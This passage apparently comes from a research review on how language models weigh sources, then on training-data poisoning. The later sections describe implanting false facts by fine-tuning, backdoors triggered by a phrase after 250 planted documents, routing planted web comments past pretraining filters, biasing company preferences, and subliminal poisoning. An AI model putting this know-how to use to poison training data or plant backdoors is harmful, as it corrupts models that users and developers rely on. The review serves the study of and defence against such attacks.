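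A misleading passage can also leave a model nearly as confident as before. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 misleading passages with science questions. Its accuracy fell from 67% to 57%, but its average stated confidence fell only from 85% to 83%, which could be due to chance. GPT-4o's confidence dropped significantly, from 93% to 88%, while its accuracy fell from 73% to 68%. Both models stated higher confidence when a passage supporting the right answer came from a more authoritative source, although their accuracy did not always improve.

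### A test with real news sites

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) introduces Learn2Discern, a benchmark that varies both the claim and its source. It has 4,248 questions with numeric answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. After a model answers, the researchers tell it that a particular news site gave a number and ask, "What do you think now?" The number is the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3.

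Ashkinaze and colleagues chose 132 real news sites, 22 for each combination of high or low reliability with high, medium or low popularity. The reliability scores came from a composite of several published ratings. They varied the sites independently of the numbers, so a reliable site was as likely to give a false answer as an unreliable one.

They set three requirements, which they call axioms:

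- **Source discernment:** a model should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one.
- **Truth discernment:** it should change its answer more when the claim brings it closer to the truth than when it does not.
- **Correct defense:** it should keep an answer that was already correct when a source contradicts it.

In a survey of 299 American chatbot users, at least 84% agreed with each of these.

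The source discernment score is the rank correlation between the size of the change and the site's reliability. It is 1 if more reliable sites always produce larger changes and 0 if reliability makes no difference. The truth discernment score replaces reliability with improvement, which is the error of the model's first answer minus the error of the claim.

Suppose the truth is 60 and the model first answers 100, an error of 40. A claim's improvement is the amount by which adopting it would reduce that error, so a claim of 60 has an improvement of 40, a claim of 120 has −20, and a claim of 180 has −80. A discerning model should move most for the claim of 60 and least for the claim of 180. A model that adopts every number can score below zero, because when its first answer was right, the most inaccurate claims move it furthest.

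Ashkinaze and colleagues ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, including these six:

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.026 | −0.04 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |

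No model scored above 0.06 on source discernment. This measure pools questions whose answers differ greatly in size, and a change of 10 is large for a percentage but tiny for a national total. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore also compared trials with the same question and the same multiplier. Models moved more for the more reliable site 51% to 52% of the time, while chance would give 50%. They counted ties as half, and models left their answers unchanged in about 48% of all trials, so even a model that weighed sources well would score well below 100%, but ties cannot explain a score this close to chance.

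A site's popularity had more influence than its reliability, with overall correlations of 0.07 and 0.03. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models have learned to use popularity as a proxy for trustworthiness. But both correlations are very small, so the main finding is that the site mattered little.

GPT-5 was the best at recognising good claims and kept 92% of its correct answers, but it had lower source discernment than GPT-4o. Newer and larger models generally had better truth discernment, but not consistently better source discernment. This suggests that they resist false claims mainly by knowing more about the subject. Consistent with this, models tended to make worse use of outside claims on datasets where their first answers were less accurate, which is where they most needed outside information (the correlation between first-answer accuracy and use of outside claims was 0.58 across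 65 combinations of model and dataset).

In this experiment, reliable sites were wrong as often as unreliable ones, so models could not have improved their accuracy by considering the source. Outside the experiment, a site's reliability helps predict whether its claims are true, particularly when a model knows too little to judge the content.

### Knowing which source is better and using it

A model might ignore a site's reliability because it misjudges the site, or because it judges the site well but doesn't use that judgement. To separate these failures, Ashkinaze and colleagues told models to rate each site's reliability from 0 to 1 and to update more for more reliable sites. They found that both failures contributed. The models' ratings were moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores, and the size of their updates only partly followed their own ratings,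 with a correlation of 0.46.

The correlation of 0.46 may even be an overestimate, because the models rated each site after seeing its claim. A model that found the claimed number absurd could have given the site a low rating for that reason, and part of the correlation would then reflect the model's opinion of the claim.

Asking models for a rating raised source discernment to 0.089, which is still close to zero. Models kept more correct answers when told to check first whether their original answer was right, and they responded better to whether claims were true when they reasoned step by step. Telling them to treat the task as Bayesian updating improved source discernment, but they changed their answers too much and abandoned more correct ones.

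Models can also judge a source correctly but fail to use that judgement when the source's history is in the prompt. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) reports that three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters identified the source with the better record 99% to 100% of the time, yet swapping the sources' histories changed their choices by only 0 to 4 percentage points. The swap had a much larger effect on other models that recognised the better source about as well, so this failure is not inevitable in language models.

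Models can also rate some news brands as far more credible than others. *Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) showed screenshots of identical articles under different mastheads to models that read images, and asked whether each outlet was a credible news source. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probability of "yes" ranged from 99.8% for the *New York Times* to 1% for the *National Enquirer* (log-odds of +6.3 and −4.6). The model's ranking correlated at 0.88 with professional ratings, but with only eight outlets, the true correlation could be much lower. The model also rated the *Daily Mail* too highly.

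When Liao and Cao added warning signs to the article itself, a respected brand could outweigh them, and the brand had about 1.8 times as much influence as the content. The question was whether the *source* was credible, so a large brand effect is to be expected, although Liao and Cao describe it as a reliability failure. The experiment shows that the model has information about outlets, but it did not test whether that information changes the model's answers to factual questions.

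### Professors, friends and dogs

Nobody knows exactly how much more a model should trust one newspaper than another, so it is hard to say how far the model's updates are from ideal. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in part of its study by stating the source's accuracy, so that Bayes' rule gives the exact ideal update.

The researchers first had three small models, Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B, answer 800 questions from MMLU, a collection of four-choice exam questions. They then added an ordinary hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", or attributed the same hint to "my friend" or "my dog". They picked X without regard to whether it was correct. To measure probabilities, they had Qwen and Gemma answer every version 500 times and SmolLM3 200 times. The models reasoned before each answer.

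A professor's hint raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by an average of 3.86 for Qwen and 3.42 for Gemma. A dog's hint raised them by 2.40 and 2.08, and a friend's hint had about the same effect as the dog's. Qwen's reasoning in one case included the line "I must trust the Dog's intuition." For Qwen, the average dog hint would raise the suggested answer's probability from 50% to 92%, and the average professor hint would raise it from 50% to 98%.

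These changes look surprisingly Bayesian. For answers that started anywhere between 10% and 90%, the average shift in log-odds was roughly the same, and the other three options kept about the same proportions to one another. A source with a fixed likelihood ratio should have exactly this effect. The models used something like the right formula, but the likelihood ratio they gave a dog, about 10, was far too high.

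### Sources that are always wrong

Now suppose a predictor is right with probability r, and when it is wrong it picks one of the three wrong options at random. If X is the right answer, the predictor names X with probability r. If another option is right, it must first make a mistake, which has probability 1 − r, and then pick X from the three wrong options. It therefore names X with probability (1 − r)/3. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is the shift that Bayes' rule prescribes:

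shift in log-odds = ln(3r/(1 − r)).

At r = 25%, the ratio is 1 and the shift is zero, because the predictor is no better than a random guess. Below 25%, the shift is negative. If a predictor is right only 5% of the time, its choice of X is evidence against X, and if it is never right, its choice of X rules X out.

Guo and colleagues gave Qwen and Gemma this description with nine different accuracies, using 200 questions for each model. The table shows seven of the accuracies.

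| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |
| 100% | +∞ | +4.41 | +2.10 |

Qwen chose the suggested option 49% of the time without a hint and 79% of the time when told that a predictor with 0% accuracy had named it. As the stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the prescribed shift rises by 5.89, while Qwen's rose by 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40.

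At 95% reliability, Qwen's shift was almost exactly right, so an experiment that used only reliable sources could have made Qwen seem to follow Bayes' rule closely. Gemma gave too much weight to unreliable sources and too little to reliable ones.

The models could move away from an answer. When the professor thought the answer was *not* X, the log-odds of X fell by an average of 3.1 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. But they failed to infer that a recommendation from a very inaccurate source is evidence against the thing it recommends.

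Even when the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average shift was +0.44 for both models. Responses varied widely, and the models sometimes rejected the suggestion because of the stated intent and sometimes treated it as an instruction. Guo and colleagues also put hints inside a mock web page and warned the models that the excerpt was untrusted and not to rely on its answer. The warning reduced the shifts by 1 to 2 units, but about 1 to 2 units remained.

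These results are strong, but they come from three weak models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters each. Guo and colleagues chose these models because sampling hundreds of reasoned answers per question from larger ones would have taken too much compute. The results don't show whether much larger models follow the same pattern.

### How much larger models differ

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested four larger models on harder multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They first recorded each model's answer without a hint. Then they told the model that a source had chosen a particular wrong option, and counted how often it switched from the right answer to that option.

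| Source of the wrong answer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject expert | 37% | 66% | 17% | 37% |
| Most people | 13% | 9% | 9% | 20% |
| Another AI assistant | 1% | 11% | 7% | 18% |
| Source right 20% of the time | 3% | 1% | 7% | 27% |
| Source right 50% of the time | 2% | 9% | 7% | 28% |
| Source right 90% of the time | 20% | 59% | 10% | 26% |

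Gemma responded strongly to the stated accuracy, and Claude less so. GPT-5.4 and Qwen hardly responded to it. GPT-5.4 rarely changed its answer, whatever the source, while Qwen followed a source that was usually wrong as readily as one that was usually right.

Following a wrong hint is sometimes the better response. These questions have up to ten options. With ten, a source that is right 90% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random multiplies the odds of its answer over any other option by 0.9/(0.1/9), or 81. GPT-5.4 answered only 46% of the questions correctly without a hint, so if it treats the description of such a source as accurate, it should seldom give its own answer enough probability to outweigh the hint.

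Another part of the experiment, in which the expert chose the right option, shows how much accuracy models would lose by ignoring good advice. Pooled over the four models, accuracy was 50% when the prompt contained an irrelevant extra sentence, 85% when the expert was right and 30% when the expert was wrong. At these rates, the models' deference to experts would raise their accuracy if experts were right more than about 36% of the time.

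However, the expert and the 90% figure were unverified claims in the prompt. Gemma's response to stated accuracy is reasonable if the statement is trustworthy, but it also gives an attacker who can write in the prompt an easy way to make a lie more persuasive.

The experiment has two limitations. The models had to answer with a single letter and without reasoning, which people rarely ask of them. Ravikiran and Vohra also did not report how often a model would switch to the same wrong option without any source, so the rates of a few percent might be ordinary fluctuation, though Gemma's 66% and 59% are too high for that.

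### Pleasing the user or believing the claim

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that much of sycophancy is models' general tendency to revise their answers in light of new text, with too much weight given to what the user says. Researchers usually explain sycophancy as an attempt to win approval.

The experiments tested two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, called Terra and Luna. They used questions the models had answered correctly and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models followed a claim from an apparently credible source far more often than one from the user. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's. The user did have some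 special influence, since models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

If models agree with users mainly to please them, they should agree less when the user won't see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told models in one condition that the user would read the answer, and in another that only a private fact-checker would. The user's mistaken belief had about the same effect on the answers in both. This is good evidence against deliberate flattery when the models answered. But user approval could still be the original cause, because a habit learned from users' ratings could persist when no user will see the answer.

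Guo and colleagues showed how such a habit could arise. They trained a small model on an artificial task, then rewarded it equally for following an informative source and one that provided no information. It learned to follow the uninformative source too, though less strongly than the informative one. They present this as a possible cause, and lacked the training records needed to test it in Qwen or Gemma.

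Sycophancy is harder to fix because agreeing with someone overlaps with learning from them. In a mixed test where half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestions 21% of the time and those from credible sources 27% of the time. The rates for Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%. Opus adopted fewer suggestions from both, so its lower rate with users does not by itself show that it is safer. Sonnet distinguished more between the user and a better source, with a gap of 20 percentage points compared with 6 for Opus.

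Instructions against sycophancy had a similar side effect, making models less willing to accept claims from reliable sources even though the instructions mentioned only the user. Shapira and colleagues also zeroed out a tiny fraction of the weights in open models, choosing ones that supported sycophancy. The models then agreed less with users and kept most of their other abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

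An answer returned by a lookup tool was among the most persuasive claims in the experiment, but a user's claim that the tool had returned that answer was nearly as persuasive for most models. This matters particularly for untrusted input because those models were responding to a description of good evidence, which is much easier to fake than the evidence itself.

### When the track record is in the prompt

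Models do better when the prompt includes a source's record. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) used an invented village where two men forecast each week whether the river will be high or low. Each prompt listed 20 weeks of forecasts and outcomes, in which one man was right 18 times and the other 10. Six models then rated how likely new forecasts were to be correct.

The formula for track records from earlier in this report, (s + 1)/(n + 2), gives the better forecaster a reliability of 19/22, or 86%, and the other 50%. Starting from even odds, a forecast should therefore be 36 percentage points more probable if the better forecaster made it. All six models rated the forecast more probable in that case, by amounts ranging from 16 points for Llama 3.3 and 19 for GPT-5 to 38 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 41 for Qwen3.5. Two came close to the 36 points this simple calculation suggests.

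Guan then had the men explain other village events, for example by attributing a summer fever to goat pens. Five of the six models rated a natural explanation 18 to 30 points more credible when the better river forecaster gave it. That is more credit than his forecasts justify, because skill at predicting water levels is little evidence that he knows what causes fevers.

The better forecaster's record had less effect when his explanation involved spirits. If he blamed the fever on spirits of the burial ground, his record added at most 6 points. This was partly because most models assigned such explanations almost no probability to begin with. In a version of the village where spirits were real, the record still had much less effect on spiritual explanations in four of the five models.

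Job titles had less predictable effects than track records. Guan attributed meaningless New Age statements to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. People in an earlier study had found the statements more credible when they came from the scientist, but the models preferred the spiritual leader in ten of twelve set-ups. When Guan rewrote the statements with equally meaningless uses of words such as "entropy" and "decoherence", most models switched to the physicist. The models seem to have judged whether the speaker suited the vocabulary, and a forger can easily match the two.

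### Does hearsay explain the weak response to sources?

In Learn2Discern, a user tells the model that a news site gave a certain number, but the model never sees the site itself. It could reasonably discount the user's report, since the user might have misquoted the site. But it should still give more weight to a claim attributed to a reliable newspaper than to one attributed to an unreliable newspaper, unless it treats the attributions as worthless.

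Ashkinaze and colleagues also tested the objection directly. They told GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini that they had searched the web and verified the site's claim, or showed them the claim as a search result. Source discernment stayed between 0.002 and 0.037, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test was large enough to detect a substantial improvement but could have missed a small one.

Newer models react to hearsay. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models how probable everyday conclusions were before and after giving them new information. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but a nearby water festival makes rain less likely. Jhang introduced the new information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The 15 model set-ups tested included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

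On average, new information moved the probabilities in the right direction by 16 to 29 percentage points, depending on the set-up. In 13 of the 15 set-ups, adding "Someone said that" reduced this movement by 2 to 9 points. We can't tell from this dataset whether that discount is the right size, because it records only the direction in which each piece of information should move the probability, not how far. In several set-ups, including those with the newest models, the hearsay wording also made models move the probability in the wrong direction more often, which a simple discount would not do.

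The newer experiments contradict any general claim that models ignore sources, because recent models respond to labels such as "expert", to stated accuracies and to the difference between learning something and hearing it. But these experiments put the clue to reliability in the prompt. Learn2Discern requires a model to remember which real websites are reliable and to use that knowledge without being told to. The newest models it tested were GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the experiments on later models did not repeat that test.

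### Trivia and news

Numeric trivia also differs from news. A model has usually learned something about the number of teachers in Angola, so it can check a site's claim against that. It has no learned answer about a resignation announced this morning, so GPT-5's tendency to keep correct answers would not protect it, and the reliability of the source would matter more. Models might also give the source more weight when they have no other evidence, as they did in Guan's invented village. Learn2Discern may therefore underestimate how well models use sources on unfamiliar subjects. However, Guan's models were given a complete track record, which readers of breaking news usually don't have.

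Repetition can reverse a model's preference for more credible sources. Jhang describes a 2026 study in which Schuster and colleagues gave models conflicting documents. The models favored claims from institutions over those from individuals and social media accounts, but the preference reversed when a claim from a less credible source appeared several times. This effect resembles the copying problem described earlier.

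### Separating what someone believes from what is true

To weigh testimony, a model must be able to accept that someone holds a belief without accepting the belief itself. The Scientist AI design depends on this ability. The KaBLE benchmark tests it by putting phrases such as "I believe that" and "Mary believes that" before true and false claims.

According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), James Zou and colleagues tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. Models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. They corrected the user instead of confirming that the user held the belief. When a third person, such as Mary, held the false belief, the accuracy of these newer models fell by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for older models.

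The small loss for Mary suggests that newer models can separate what someone believes from what is true, and that their errors when the believer is the user have another cause. Most likely, post-training has taught them to correct users' mistakes, which is normally helpful. The third-person result is more relevant to weighing sources, because a source is usually someone other than the user.

The benchmark's preprint, *Belief in the Machine* (2024), also includes harder tasks, such as tracking which of two people holds a belief and what one person knows about another's knowledge. A later study, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026), tested 18 verbs in place of "believe", along with instructions that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The models' success depended on the phrasing.

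## Training experiments with false and poisoned text

A model that makes little use of a source named in a prompt may still have learned more from some sources than from others during training. Researchers can test this by training a model on text they wrote themselves, changing one feature of the text, training again and comparing the answers. Training is expensive, so most of these experiments use small models or only fine-tune existing ones.

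### Learning which label to trust

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) started with a list of 4,000 famous people and gave most of them made-up aliases. Some training texts were definitions, stating for example that "xyz" was Cleopatra. Others were questions and answers about an alias, such as what xyz did (she was a queen). Each definition began with one of two random strings of characters, which served as labels. The good label appeared only on definitions that agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, and the bad label only on definitions that didn't.

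The researchers then trained the same model, which had 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions of new aliases. This second dataset contained no questions, so the labels were the only hint about which definitions to rely on. Afterwards the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the good label. It had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, so it had memorised those with the bad label too, but they affected its answers less. The difference was small but consistent across 20 repetitions.

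When each label was right only half the time, the model treated the two labels alike. When the good label was right for 95% of people and the bad label was wrong for 95%, the few false definitions with the good label influenced the model more than the few true definitions with the bad label. A source with a good record can therefore mislead a model in training, much as it misled the Bayesian receiver earlier in this report.

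One result does not fit the idea of learned trust. When asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a third label it had never seen than on those with the good label. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, but the model may have mainly learned to discount the bad label.

The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. A much smaller network trained from scratch on number puzzles also showed it weakly. But all the data was artificial, and the source of every definition was marked in the same place, unlike on web pages.

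### Truthful personas

Without labels, a model would have to recognise reliable writers by other features, such as a formal style or agreement with known facts. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models group truthful writers into a "persona" and can then imitate the whole group, even on subjects where they have seen text from only some of its members.

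They tested this by fine-tuning Alpaca, an early chat model, on true answers to most of the questions in TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. The other 164 questions were about unrelated facts, so the model could not have learned their answers from the fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning | Truthful answers, automatic grading | Truthful answers, human grading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% |
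| True answers | 74% | 58% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% |
| Ordinary trivia | 24% | 15% |

The model evidently stored more true answers than it had been giving. But many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer, so the model may partly have learned to answer "no". On a different set of 83 misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, a difference within the margin of error.

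In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained small networks on sums by invented writers, each sum labelled with its writer. Each symbol had a right and a wrong meaning. For example, a symbol might stand for addition, but some writers used it for subtraction and answered 1 instead of 5 for the numbers 3 and 2. If two of the writers were usually right about every symbol, the network predicted right answers from another truthful writer, even for a symbol it had never seen that writer use. If the two were instead right about different symbols, it predicted wrong answers even from the most truthful of the other writers, because the writer he most resembled was wrong about the unseen symbol.

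The persona therefore forms only if the same sources are right about many things, which a single reliability score also requires. Because a model may identify these sources by their style, a liar could pass as one of them by imitating it.

### Adding the name of the website

Developers usually pretrain models on text with no record of where it came from. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a media literacy benchmark, argues that this forces models to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. An obvious remedy is to start each document with the name of its website.

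Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, ran a simple test with invented biographies. They measured how many bits of information about the people a model stored per parameter. Each useful biography appeared 100 times during training. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the model stored one twentieth as much of the useful information as it did without junk. When they added a special marker to the start of every useful biography, without telling the model what the marker meant, it stored half as much as it did without junk.

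However, the junk consisted of biographies that were not false but described 100 million other invented people, most of whom appeared once or not at all. The marker therefore identified text that was worth memorising because it would come up again. A propaganda site that repeats the same claims on every page would also be worth memorising in this sense, and naming the site might help a model learn its claims.

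Later studies on real web pages also found a gain in efficiency, but they differ on the cause. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), short topic labels such as "technology leader biography" worked about as well as domain names, which suggests that the benefit came from sorting documents into groups. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that only web addresses sped up training, while labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference. A model given web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained normally on 100 billion. *Beyond URLs* (2025) adds that the domain and the rest of the address both help, and that the rest usually indicates the topic.

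These gains are in scores on general benchmarks. A model could improve its scores by learning what kind of text each website publishes, without giving a reliable website more weight when it contradicts an unreliable one.

### Consistent lies and scattered mistakes

A model without information about sources might still favour true statements because they are consistent with one another. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems that each appeared twice in the training text, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would assign the correct solution a probability of 50%.

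When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%. On a related dataset, larger models with up to 3 billion parameters gave it 54% to 57%. When every wrong solution followed the same false rule, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct one 49% and the larger models gave it 49% to 51%, so the preference for truth disappeared. It also disappeared with Wikipedia paragraphs in which Krestnikov replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo".

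Simpler measurements make models look much better. The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a higher probability than a single wrong solution 87% of the time. But if half the solutions are correct and the errors take ten equally common forms, a model that only copies frequencies gives the correct solution 50% and each wrong one 5%, so the correct solution ranks higher in every such comparison. Krestnikov's main measure avoids this problem by adding up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions.

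When the errors were consistent, their frequency mattered a lot. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. The exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each problem, where the model still preferred the correct solution in 56% of pairs. This suggests that some consistent errors may be easier to reject than others, though Krestnikov has no explanation for the result.

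The experiments used small models and artificial data, but the result matches the theory of malicious errors. Training did least to remove the kind of error that liars produce when they agree on a story.

### Implanting false facts

Training a model to accept a false claim usually requires overcoming what it has already learned. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how hard this is for Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They chose 24 false claims, ranging from plausible recent news to an inverse cube law of gravity. For each claim, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

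The fine-tuning usually worked, and the models did much more than repeat the false claims. For the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, the researchers tested whether the model would use the wrong temperature when writing software for a smart oven. Models generally used all but the most absurd false claims in tasks like this. They also defended most claims through a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions.

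Training typically began to implant the false claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Success depended on the probability the model had originally given the false version, which explained about 60% of the variation on most tests. The inverse cube law was hard to implant fully. A model trained on it used the law in physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

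Slocum and colleagues found that the apparent credibility of the documents hardly mattered. The model accepted claims to about the same extent whether the documents attributed them to famous people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody. The label experiment may have turned out differently because the model there had seen one label proved right and the other proved wrong, whereas here all the documents about a claim agreed. With thousands of documents repeating a claim, the names may have had little further effect.

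### Backdoors and the 250-document result

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants through training data and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Documents planted in the training data taught a model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. As is standard, the larger models trained on proportionally more text.

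The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100 documents. The number of planted examples also mattered much more than their share of the data in fine-tuning experiments, where the researchers varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The trigger is a phrase that ordinary text does not contain, so every example the model sees of what follows it comes from the attacker, however large the rest of the training text is. Text about France names the right capital many times, and a larger collection names it more often. The result therefore does not mean that 250 documents could stop a model from predicting Paris as the capital of France.

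Suppose the smallest model's training text includes 1,000 correct statements of a fact, and the number of correct statements grows in proportion to the text. An ideal text predictor gives the false version a probability equal to its share of all the statements about that fact, correct and false.

| | 600-million-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
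| Share taken up by Souly and colleagues' 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Correct statements of the fact | 1,000 | about 21,700 |
| Ideal prediction for the false version after 250 false statements | 20% | 1.1% |
| False statements needed for a 20% prediction | 250 | about 5,400 |

If attacks had to poison a fixed share of the training text, they would become harder as training collections grew. Earlier work on pretraining attacks assumed a share of 0.1%, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. An attack that needs 250 documents regardless of the collection's size becomes relatively easier, because a larger collection gives the attacker more places to put them.

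Obscure facts are closer to the backdoor case. A larger crawl will not add thousands of pages about a little-known company, so the number of false pages needed to outweigh the accurate ones stays about the same.

### Flipping well-known facts

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied what happens when developers update a model by continuing its pretraining on new text. They used 52 items, mostly simple facts such as the fastest land animal or the atomic number of gold, and four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The new text consisted entirely of true and false statements about these items, written in styles such as those of news, encyclopedias and forums.

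| False share of the new text | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" when the false share is 50% or more, but in the detailed results only the two highest shares exceed 55%. The models did not become less certain as the false share grew. The proportion of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25% to 35%, while false answers replaced correct ones.

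A model's preferences often stayed stable for a long stretch of training and then moved quickly towards the false answers. When the text contained only false statements, a change was visible after about 1,000 training steps, or 100,000 tokens. The shift may look sudden partly because the measure counts an answer as flipped as soon as the false version becomes slightly more probable than the true one. Even so, someone who checks a model only occasionally could miss the change.

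Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, the opposite of what the calculation for well-documented facts would suggest. But this experiment removed the main protection those facts have, because the new text contained no unrelated text and, at the highest shares of false statements, few or no correct ones. Real updates include much unrelated and accurate text, so the percentages do not show how much misinformation it would take to change a deployed model.

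### From a comment box to the training data

Whether an attacker can get anything into the training text at all depends on which pages developers collect and what they remove. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated this for comments that outsiders leave on other people's websites. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and replaced existing comments in their own copies of the pages with planted ones. They then ran the pages through the software that prepares data for Olmo 3, an open model. Of every 10,000 pages, the following numbers remain at each stage:

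| Stage | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Pages in the crawl | 10,000 |
| Have comments | 340 |
| Comment is still there after text extraction | 244 |
| Pass basic rules on length, repetition and so on | 70 |
| Pass the language filter | 28 |
| Pass the quality filter | 13 |

The result is 0.13% of pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the same collection (0.067%). At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker who picked pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to get 250 planted comments into the data.

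The comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain fewer than 10,000 words, far less text than Souly and colleagues' 250 backdoor documents, which totaled 420,000 tokens. Graf and colleagues did not post anything on live websites, and some sites have protections against automated comments that a saved page does not show. The estimate is therefore better evidence that the route exists than that an attack through it would succeed.

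Researchers pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing short planted passages that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then tested how often each model preferred the favoured company in new comparisons. For the largest model, this rate rose from about 52% to 71% when planted text made up 0.1% of the tokens, and to 64% when it made up 0.001%.

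When planted text made up 0.001% of the training data, the effect grew with model size, from 3 percentage points for the smallest model to 11 for the largest. But larger models also trained on more text, so the same share meant more planted tokens. Most of the difference between sizes disappears when the models are compared by number of planted tokens.

| Model | Planted share | Planted tokens | Shift towards the favoured company |
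|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million parameters | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million parameters | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million parameters | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The amount of planted text predicted the shift much better than its share of the training data did, even though these models were not learning a backdoor. The training data probably contains fewer clear statements against an opinion comparing two companies than against a false claim about the capital of France, so a fixed amount of planted text would shift the opinion more easily.

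Graf and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on ordinary chat and safety examples, with no planted text. At the 0.1% share, the smallest model kept 40% of its shift and the largest kept only 14%, or 2.6 points. This is encouraging, but the largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than current chatbots, so the trend can't be assumed to hold for them without a test.

Backdoors may respond differently to post-training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether theirs would survive it, and they describe earlier results as inconclusive. In one of these studies, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they had not planted the backdoors during pretraining. Any difference may arise because ordinary chat examples never contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't directly teach the model to respond to it normally.

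### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where diluting planted text with clean text strengthens its effect. In one experiment, a model instructed to answer only in German wrote lists of numbers, containing no German words, for a user called Michael. The researchers fine-tuned another copy of the same model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 number lists written for other users without the German instruction to the training data, the model answered Michael's ordinary questions in German 72% of the time, but did not do so for anyone else.

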